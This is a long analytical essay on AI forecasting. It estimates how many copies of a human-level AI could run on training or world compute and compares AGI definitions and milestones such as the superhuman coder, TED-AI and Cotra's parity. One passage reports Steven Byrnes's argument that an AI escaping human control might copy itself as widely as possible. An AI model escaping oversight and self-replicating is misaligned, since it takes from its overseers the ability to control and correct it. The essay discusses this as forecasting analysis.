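Holden Karnofsky's estimate is about 2,000 times as high. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy, which gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy.

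These figures are loosely based on a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a guide, and they don't fit language models well. At 10 tokens per second, a copy that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second has 5 trillion parameters. Training it with 10³⁰ FLOP would take 33 quadrillion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as in the example above. With 20 tokens per parameter instead, the same training compute would produce a much larger model. Each copy would need 18 times as much compute to run, so there would be about 17 million copies. That is still several times the number of people in the US armed forces. Karnofsky also expected the first copies to earn money and rent more hardware.

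In 2024 a group of participants in a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety tried several ways of dividing the available compute by the compute per copy. Their results for a system trained around 2030 differ by a factor of almost 800,000:

| Assumption about running costs | Copies around 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token grows as fast as training compute | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain | 22 million |
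| Each chip's output falls in proportion to the size of the model | 20 million to 225 million |
| Cost per token stays the same as for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The ranges in the first and third rows reflect different assumptions about how many tokens per second equal one human, from 1.2 (typing speed) to 13.3 (a generous allowance for speaking, writing and thinking).

The lowest estimate uses GPT-3's ratio of training compute to compute per token of output, which is about 900 billion. This ratio is three times the number of training tokens, which was 300 billion for GPT-3, so the method assumes that a model in 2030 would be trained on no more text than GPT-3 was. The participants found this method the least appealing. The highest estimate has the opposite problem, because it assumes that training compute grows 9,000-fold while the compute per token stays the same. Better algorithms could offset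 part of that growth, but probably not all of it.

They also considered systems that match human work only by writing far more than a person would. If a system needs 1,000 times as many tokens, 22 million copies do the work of only 22,000 people. Their overall range runs from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human equivalents, which seems fair given how much the methods' results differ. Their average over all methods and years, 2.8 billion, is less useful because it isn't an estimate for any particular year.

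In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5 on existing chips. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal the thoughts of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a METR task that takes a person an hour, and by that measure the same output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

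The same two measures give very different estimates of how many people one copy equals. A copy that writes 10 tokens per second around the clock produces 864,000 tokens a day. That equals the thoughts of 3.6 people, or between a tenth and all of one person's work on METR's tasks. The 143,000 copies could therefore equal anywhere from 15,000 to 500,000 workers.

### One training run or all the world's chips

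Steven Byrnes, who had also criticised Ngo's definition, thought the BlueDot participants should have emphasised that they were counting only the copies that the training compute could run. He argued that in many situations the relevant number is how many copies could run on most of the world's chips. If someone leaked the model, people everywhere would run it. An AI that escaped human control might copy itself as widely as possible. Rivals might also soon build something similar. Even if none of this happened, a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid all other customers for cloud computing, then use its profits to rent more.

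The participants had expected competitors to keep their chips, and governments to keep an AGI on secure machines. They replied to Byrnes that a few rival companies would only multiply the count by a small number, that a barely general AI was less likely to escape, and that long-term contracts would probably reserve some of the world's compute. They agreed that a count for the whole world would be interesting. Byrnes accepted that an AGI might run only on its developer's chips for a while, but he doubted that anything in that period would affect what came after.

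Byrnes seems right about the long run, and the participants about the first few months. Counting the whole world's chips instead of OpenAI's would multiply the number of copies by seven to ten, which is small compared with the differences between methods. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A direct estimate for the world is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, chips worldwide could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. At 10 tokens per second per copy, that is 50 million to 2 billion copies. Capacity more than triples each year.

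The size of a training run may be a poor guide even to how many chips its developer has. Anthropic said in December 2026 that outside estimates of its training compute tend to be too high. An outsider who overestimates training compute will usually also overestimate how many copies the company could run, unless the only error is in the model's size.

But Anthropic also has many chips. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If all of that went on chips at $2 an hour each, it would rent about 2 million chips for the quarter. The BlueDot participants expected the largest training run of 2026 to take almost 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, these chips could do that in about six days, or in 17 days at a third of full speed. A count that assumes a 100-day training run would therefore leave out most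 of the copies Anthropic could run.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a system could far surpass humans. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Extra copies help most directly with the collective kind. Bostrom thinks it would excel at problems that split into parts that can be checked separately, but he doubts, for example, that an office full of hack writers could produce what Proust wrote alone.

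Owners can run copies faster by running fewer of them, but the number of copies falls by a larger factor than the speed rises. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Making copies about ten times faster therefore cut the number each chip could serve by a factor of about 300, from 236 to less than one. Specialised chips may reduce this loss. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company using them could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, on 6% of its compute. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit them.

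Speed matters most when steps have to happen in order. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, and on 10 of those days each step needs the result of the one before. With n copies that each work at human speed, the project takes

*10 + 90/n*

days. Ten copies need 19 days and ten million need just over 10. Ten copies that each work ten times as fast need only 1.9. Real research also involves waiting for experiments, and more chips can shorten that wait. *AutoScientists* (2026) gave a fixed team of AI agents one, two or four chips for parallel experiments, and the speed-up was less than proportional. Each experiment took only a few minutes, and the time that the agents needed for reasoning and for handling data stayed the same. Faster agents would have helped there, while more chips had a limited effect.

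### Many attempts at the same task

The simplest way to use extra copies is to give them all the same task and keep the best result. If each copy succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and someone can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If each copy independently has a probability p = 5% of success, at least one of ten copies succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds 99.4% of the time. If p = 0, even ten million copies all fail. For a given model, p seems to be close to 0 on many tasks. For example, GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of METR tasks near its time horizon.

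Even when every attempt earns some score, the gains soon get small. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran agents on 12 tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code for AI chips and writing formal proofs. The agents used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and worked for 12 hours each. Fifty independent agents already achieved 81–100% of the improvement that a hundred did. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n scores is

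*μ + aₙσ*

where aₙ is 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and about 4.9 for a million. Going from a hundred copies to a million therefore adds slightly less than going from one copy to a hundred. Real scores also tend to have a ceiling, which makes the last copies worth even less.

When nobody can tell which attempt is best, the copies can vote, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to correct for this. If every pair of copies has a correlation of ρ, then n copies are worth

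*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of just 1%, ten million copies are worth about a hundred.

The copies in the experiments were far more alike than that. Thirty copies that could see one another's answers and revise their own produced as much variety as 1.8 independent copies on maths problems, and 1.2 on multiple-choice questions. Thirty copies that only reconsidered their own answers produced as much as about 6 on the maths problems. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean low accuracy, since copies that all agree on the right answer also get one. Most of the models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026. Of the remedies Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on variety.

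### Dividing the work

Copies can also work on different parts of a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same total compute for each. On financial analysis, which splits up easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task whose steps depend on one another, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. These results show that one agent is better for some tasks when compute is fixed, but not what happens when an owner pays for more compute to run extra copies.

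In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) let costs rise. A lead agent could pass work to other agents, and the team had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working version whose code they couldn't see. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Most also took up to 3.8 times as long, partly because some lead agents had to wait while their workers ran.

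The effect of adding workers depended on their job. Workers who explored the original program and planned the new one remained useful as their number grew. With more than four workers writing code, the program was split across more files, which the lead agent had to fit together, and the results stopped improving. Extra testers also added little. But on a second benchmark, which supplies the program's structure in advance, dividing the coding among workers helped most. The best number of copies can therefore differ between projects.

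In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, combining small teams with repeated attempts usually worked best. Each team of ten had a forum where its members could post their findings. Ten such teams beat a single team of 100 by 8–30% on all four tasks that allowed the comparison, and the teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64. Across the 12 tasks, the best of ten teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. The difference was largest in formalising a difficult theorem, where the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

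The same experiments also bear on Bostrom's distinctions. On one task, doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by less than a point, while adding a second agent for the same 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. Teams of the small model also did better on four of eight tasks than five runs of a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same cost. So more agents can sometimes make up for lower quality, at least when a program can score the results. None of these experiments used teams of more than 100 agents, so they are weak evidence about what 143,000 could do together.

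### Apples out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why AI agents can improve an algorithm faster than people at first and then fall behind. Both authors work at METR, which later drew on the model for its expenditure horizon. They compare the algorithm to an apple tree on which every apple is a possible improvement. People can reach all the apples but find them slowly. Agents find apples quickly but can reach only the lowest ones, which make up a share λ of the total. Let h be the search effort of people and a the search effort of agents, each equal to spending times the rate at which it finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

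*λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)*

where the first term counts the low apples and the second counts the high ones. The second term doesn't contain a, so no number of agents can reduce it.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 30 of them within an agent's reach. In a week, one agent finds half of the remaining apples that it can reach, and one person finds a tenth of all those that remain. If several agents or several people search separate trees for a week, they pick this many apples:

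| Number of searchers | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 65.1 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 100.0 |

Agents do better than people when one is compared with one, but worse when three are compared with three. From a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could achieve as much on such problems as a professional does in a week to a month. An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits the pattern. His agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days and found about 20 that worked. Together, these made training about 11% faster, but most were minor adjustments to settings, and he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

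In the model, every agent has the same reach, however many there are. This seems too simple, because in the theorem task, agents that shared their findings got much further than the best of 100 that didn't. A team can apparently reach higher than any of its members, though it presumably has a limit too. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the possibility that human discoveries bring new apples within the agents' reach. In their model, a stronger AI has a higher λ, so one copy of a new AI may find improvements that ten million copies of the old one would have missed.

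### Whether n copies make a (t,n)-AGI

In general, n copies of a t-AGI are not a (t,n)-AGI. Even when n is 1, a (t,n)-AGI has to beat the best person in the world, not just most experts. With larger n, it also has to beat groups whose members know different things and can divide the work to match. Copies of one model start out with the same knowledge and gaps. In the apple example, the agents win at n = 1 and lose at every n of 3 or more.

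Ngo's definition also makes the number of copies nearly irrelevant, because it gives the system unlimited time. One copy could do the work of each of the others in turn, keeping notes as it went. Whatever ten million copies achieve in a day, it could achieve in ten million days, or about 27,000 years, and the result would still count. Extra copies could only make the system pass sooner, except on tasks that have to happen in real time, such as a negotiation.

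The number of copies matters a great deal once the AI has a deadline, as the humans do. Suppose a court needs 1,000 separate legal opinions by tomorrow. A thousand copies of a 1-day AGI that works at human speed would probably do at least as well as a thousand typical lawyers. But these are a thousand one-day tasks, so they are a poor test of teamwork. If the job is a single merger contract in which every clause affects the others, a thousand copies might do no better than ten. The same may be true of a thousand lawyers, so the AI's coordination problems count against it only if they are worse than the humans'.

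To compare a team of AI copies with a human team, a tester could give five engineers a week to build something, give the AI the same week and budget, and report how many copies the AI used and how fast they ran.

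## Definitions that state speed, copies and compute

A few forecasters include the number of copies, their speed and the compute in their definitions. The most detailed definition of this kind is in *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. Its main milestone is the superhuman coder.

### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder by two conditions. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute budget. The agents must also, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

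The tasks are the coding involved in AI research, in every researcher's specialty, but not deciding which experiments to run. "30 times as fast" refers to finished work, so an agent that writes at 100 times human speed but throws away nine drafts out of ten is only 10 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because they expected AI companies to be spending about that share on automating research by the time the milestone arrived. They give no comparable reason for either figure of 30, which stands for "substantially more".

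A company with 500 research engineers would need 15,000 agents, or 30 per engineer. At 30 times human speed, they would do the work of 450,000 people. In a correction from December 2025, Lifland gave speed more weight by assuming that making workers 10 times as fast is worth as much as having 100 times as many, presumably because some steps have to happen in order. On that assumption, the agents multiply the company's engineering labour by 30 × 30², or 27,000.

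A system could do all the coding and still be too slow or expensive to qualify. Jurkovic guessed that the first capable systems would cost 10 to 100 times as much per hour as a human engineer, though he thought they might be cheap from the start. Lifland's median estimate of the time needed to close the gap in cost and speed was about 7 months. With the correction, it would have been between 9 months and nearly two years.

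The definition omits task length and reliability, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to add both to make their forecasts. They chose 80% reliability, partly because METR reports 80% horizons. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks that take top engineers six months. Because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and its human testers are slower than the best engineers, he converted this to a horizon of 10 years on METR's scale, with an interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic used the same definition but put the required METR horizon at 1.5 months, 80 times shorter than Lifland's.

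### The Automated Coder and TED-AI

The AI Futures Project has since dropped both figures of 30. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the Automated Coder, which only has to replace a company's human coders. If an AI company of today replaced all its coders with Automated Coders running on 5% of its compute, it would have to progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) described the same milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both versions compare a company with only AI coders to one with only human coders. But the newer wording omits the 5% and lets salaries affect the answer, since an employer might prefer slightly worse coders that cost much less.

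A further milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, adds "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). It gets only 1% of the company's compute for this, because companies currently spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding.

The model's closest milestone to AGI is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which must be at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". The model's test for this vague phrase is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare. It needn't do all these jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI compute. The group says it has basically abandoned the term AGI, although its charts of "AGI" forecasts show TED-AI.

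### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He defined it in an October 2024 essay and repeated the definition unchanged in January 2026. The system has to be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" (quoted in Leonhard, 2024, *Defining artificial general intelligence*) and able to carry out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own. Under the definition as given in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the resources that trained the system can also run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

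These ranges run from the work of 20 million people (two million copies at 10 times human speed) to the work of 900 million (nine million copies at 100 times). Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports that Amodei asked readers in January 2026 to picture 50 million people. The chips used for the 100-day training run in the earlier example could run about 520,000 copies at roughly human speed, so even the low end of the range would take nearly 40 times as many chips.

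Tying the number of copies to the training resources means, oddly, that training a model more efficiently can disqualify it. If a developer learns to train the same model on a tenth of the chips, those chips can run only a tenth as many copies, and the model may no longer qualify. The developer might own plenty of other chips, but they don't count under the definition.

Amodei also expects the copies to work together as human colleagues would. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a Public Knowledge Project commentary in an AGI journal, treats his description as a checklist of five properties and lists coordinating many copies among the significant obstacles. This fits the experiments with agent teams, in which adding copies often helped little. Amodei's definition leaves out price and reliability, so a system that made a disastrous mistake once a week might still meet it.

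### Cotra's milestones

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined AI research as fully automated if firing all the leading AI company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a figure she called "pretty arbitrary". By April, *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) had set out three thresholds that don't need a percentage.

Let 100 be the rate of progress when people and AI work together:

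- **Adequacy:** AI alone makes some progress, however slow.
- **Parity:** AI alone makes more progress than people alone.
- **Supremacy:** AI alone makes more progress than 100, so people only get in the way.

Suppose a company progresses at a rate of 100 with people and AI together, 30 with people alone and 40 with AI alone. Removing the AI would lower the rate by 70 and removing the people would lower it by 60, so the company has reached parity. The two losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI complement each other. The company is still far from Cotra's January milestone, because firing the staff would slow progress by 60%. The Automated Coder is essentially parity for coding alone. Chess has passed supremacy, since a computer wins more games per dollar without a human partner than with one.

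Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones. None of them specifies compute, copies or speed. The result depends on how much of these the company or industry has, so buying more chips could bring parity closer without any improvement in the model. Adequacy is also hard to notice, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. In April Cotra thought AI research hadn't reached adequacy, but for that reason wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it had.

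On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had already proposed another replacement for AGI, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots and power plants they need, that could make more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Whether AI meets this definition depends partly on deployment, because even a capable AI can't maintain a power grid if nobody has built the robots. She considers that an advantage. She expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

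### In the laboratory or in the field

In Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, Steve Newman lists ten parameters that a forecaster should specify, but does not set values for them: cost, availability, quality, independence, speed, training status, real-world applicability, reliability and safety, physical ability, and adoption. The possibilities range from a single disembodied system that fills a data centre and barely works to a world where a factory can order 1,000 affordable robot workers for Monday morning.

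The stage of the rollout that matters depends on the concern. A few expert-level systems might be enough to design a biological weapon, while transforming the whole economy would take many millions of systems, probably with physical bodies. Newman therefore wants forecasters to predict the whole rollout rather than give one date.

His example for cost is a human-level AGI that runs at either $1,000 an hour, which he calls a laboratory curiosity, or $1 an hour, which would be "profoundly transformative". The rates he used in 2023 had costs falling about tenfold every two years, so the thousandfold drop would take six years. Lifland and Jurkovic cite an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance was falling 50-fold a year, which would shorten this to 21 months. But that estimate comes mostly from exam-style questions and may not hold for agents that work for days.

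The table compares the conditions each definition sets. For Cotra it shows parity in AI research.

| | Superhuman coder | Automated Coder (2025) | TED-AI | Amodei's powerful AI | Cotra's parity | Newman's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Coding for AI research | A company's coding | 95% of US remote jobs | Most relevant fields | AI research | Depends on the concern |
| Comparator | Company's best engineer | Its human coders without AI | Top human experts | Nobel Prize winners | Human researchers without AI | Mediocre to world-class |
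| Task length | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Hours to weeks | Not stated | Not listed |
| Reliability | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Listed, no value |
| Speed | 30 times human | Not stated | Not stated | 10–100 times human | Not stated | Listed, no value |
| Copies | 30 per research engineer | Enough to replace the coders | Enough for any 10% of the jobs | Millions | Not stated | A thousand to a billion |
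| Compute or cost | 5% of company's compute | 5% of company's compute | 50% of US AI compute | Chips used for training | Not stated | Cost per hour |

Reliability is the largest gap. Newman lists it without a value, and the others leave it out.

### The same system at $1,000 and at $1 an hour

Consider as an example a hypothetical system whose work is good enough for every definition in the table. At first, it costs $1,000 to do work that takes a human an hour, whether one copy takes an hour or a faster copy takes two minutes. A hypothetical company with 500 research engineers, all of whom write code, owns the system. The company's chips cost $2 million an hour to run, and a quarter of them were used to train the system. The United States has ten times as many AI chips as the company, and 40 million remote jobs.

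Each compute limit implies a maximum price for an hour of one person's work. A superhuman coder may use 5% of the company's chips, or $100,000 an hour, to do the work of 450,000 engineers, or 22 cents each. An Automated Coder may use the same $100,000 an hour to replace 500 engineers, or $200 each. A TED-AI may use $10 million an hour for 4 million jobs, or $2.50 each. Amodei's definition allows $500,000 an hour for the work of at least 20 million people, or 2.5 cents each.

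| Definition | Highest price per hour of work | At $1,000 | At $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's powerful AI | $0.025 | Fail | Fail |
| Superhuman coder | $0.22 | Fail | Fail |
| TED-AI | $2.50 | Fail | Pass |
| Automated Coder (2025) | $200 | Fail | Pass |
| Cotra's parity | Not fixed | Unclear | Pass |
| Cotra's adequacy | Not fixed | Pass | Pass |
| t-AGI | No limit | Pass | Pass |

Parity is unclear at $1,000 because the company's whole budget would pay for only 2,000 copies and leave nothing for experiments. At $1, a tenth of the budget would pay for 200,000 copies. The Automated Coder's limit would rise to $840 if the copies worked around the clock and the engineers worked 40 hours a week, but the $1,000 system would still fail.

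At $1 an hour, the system is far cheaper than any engineer, but it does not meet two of the definitions. Amodei's powerful AI and the superhuman coder both require an enormous amount of extra labour, which is different from replacing the workers a company already has. TED-AI is a more useful definition for someone worried about unemployment, while someone worried about a sudden acceleration of AI research might prefer the superhuman coder.

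### What precision costs

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview about the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he thinks working out specific hypotheses is valuable even when each is unlikely. The same applies to milestones. "Human-level AI" would describe the system in the example at either price, so the extra detail is needed to distinguish the two cases.

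One drawback is that outsiders can't check the figures, since few people outside an AI company know how many research engineers it has or what share of its chips runs coding agents. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now track the Automated Coder mainly through coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They think the milestone corresponds to an uplift of about 20 times. But estimates of recent uplift vary a lot. A METR trial found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 times in an internal survey, and Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

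Better trials may not resolve this soon. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls its trial method unreliable because some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each one took. Company surveys avoid these problems, but employees may overestimate how much their company's product helps.

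Some definitions are exact but impossible to test. The AI Futures Model defines a Superintelligent AI Researcher as one whose lead over the top human researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median researcher. If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 9 above the median. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine billion billion reaches that level, so there is nobody to compare the AI with. The model's explanation suggests imagining researchers from parallel Earths instead.

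Arbitrary thresholds matter most near complete automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research, so it needs a cut-off. As in Newman's example of a partly automated job, the work left to people limits the speed-up, to 1/(1 − f) if AI does a share f. Automating 95% of the work therefore makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 100 times for 99% and 1,000 times for 99.9%, so two forecasters who both say "nearly all" could mean very different research speeds. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually automates all coding, so "full automation" can happen in that model but never in METR's.

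Milestones that refer to one company can also move when the company changes. If the company in the example laid off 400 of its 500 engineers, a superhuman coder would have to do the work of only 90,000 people. The price limit would rise from 22 cents to $1.11, so the $1 system would pass. The Automated Coder partly avoids this problem by specifying a present-day company, although that baseline will need updating as companies grow.

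### Whether any threshold is useful

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a better threshold. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose builders could see that it had worked and whose effects were immediate. They argue that no level of AI ability would be as easy to recognize or take effect as quickly. They say that even very capable AI will take decades to spread through the economy, and that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

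They find a flaw in each of the usual kinds of definition. They argue that tests of behaviour encourage developers to improve scores without making systems more useful, and that human-like understanding is hard to observe. They also agree with Rebecca Johnson that economic definitions depend on social conditions as well as on the system.

They add that Amodei's definition mixes capability with power. Proving a theorem is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are things people can allow or forbid. This is a fair criticism of the definition as a laboratory test. But anyone estimating danger has to consider both capability and power, and a definition that lists them separately makes that easier.

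The claim that declarations of AGI have no consequences is too strong, since OpenAI's revenue-sharing with Microsoft once depended on such a declaration. But that consequence came from a contract, and the companies soon dropped the condition, which supports the view that AGI is a poor basis for decisions.

A threshold can be useful without marking a sudden change. A river has no exact height at which it becomes dangerous, but a town can sensibly agree in advance to evacuate when the water reaches four metres. Specific milestones also make it easier to see where people disagree. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss one such milestone, the self-sufficient AI population. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent and Lee thinks it might never happen, though both could probably have agreed that AI was "getting more general".

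Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might learn to improve itself without limit, and they want early warning of it. They point out that AGI definitions don't provide this, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. The Automated Coder and Cotra's research milestones are meant to give that warning, so the argument against AGI as a milestone doesn't rule them out. These milestones would give a more dependable warning if companies had to report how much compute their AI systems use for research and how much progress slows without those systems.

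## How the definition changes the forecast

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by months or by most of a century, even if forecasters' views about AI stay the same. The widest recorded gap comes from surveys of AI researchers.

### Every task or every occupation

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some for the date of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and others for the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The two dates should be close together, but in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 they were at least 69 years apart:

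| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent gave three estimates, either the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chance at three set times. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year at which the average reached 50%. They assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views about AI, and the gap must come mostly from the questions.

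Grace and colleagues didn't know why the two questions got different answers. If both describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, but the questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered four, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the hardest cases. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. "Task" may also suggest something short and well defined, while an occupation includes responsibility for the result.

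These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters can correct these errors as they see more progress, but that won't remove differences between forecasts that come from how AGI is defined.

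### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. Each asks when someone will announce a single, unified system that passes four tests:

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test of the Loebner Prize kind | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions |
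| Maths or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT maths section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Play or physical skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from written instructions |

The model car requirement probably affects the stronger question's date the most. Language models had reached the required 90% average on the exam questions by 2024, but even a system that proves famous theorems would not qualify until someone connected it to a sufficiently skilful robot. On the weaker question, a model could far exceed the required SAT score and still not meet the condition, because developers have little reason to keep old SAT exams out of their training data. Neither question limits compute or copies.

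On 4 September 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog gave Metaculus's median date for AGI as February 2033. The reader didn't say which Metaculus question the date came from, but it was probably the stronger one, whose forecasts have generally been several years later than those for the weaker one. The stronger question requires the AI to be able to assemble a model car, which remote work doesn't require, so its date isn't directly comparable with a forecast for remote work.

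### Tenfold every 18 months, or faster and faster

In the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ngo how long it would take before AI could work coherently towards a goal for several days. In an answer he called "very haphazard", Ngo said he thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months. He treated a day as about 10,000 seconds, so reaching it would take four tenfold increases, or six years. He therefore expected coherence over several days in six to seven years, around 2029 or 2030. He said more careful work could persuade him to double or halve the 18 months.

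Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He predicted 100 seconds for 2025, compared with 25 at Ngo's rate, then 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) for 2026, and 10,000 seconds less than a year after that. He reasoned that AI that was very good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a little more training to do much longer ones. It would also be automating part of AI research by then, which would bring the next improvement sooner. He warned that his forecast and Ngo's wouldn't diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late".

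Nobody has measured t across most cognitive tasks, so we can use METR's software horizons to test only the growth rates. In March 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's January 2026 suite, 210 times the one second that Ngo started from. GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, had a horizon of about a working week. The horizon grew nearly 700-fold, or tenfold every 15 months on average, so Ngo's guess about the growth rate was quite good.

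The rate has changed over that period, though. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's guess | 5.4 months | 18 months |
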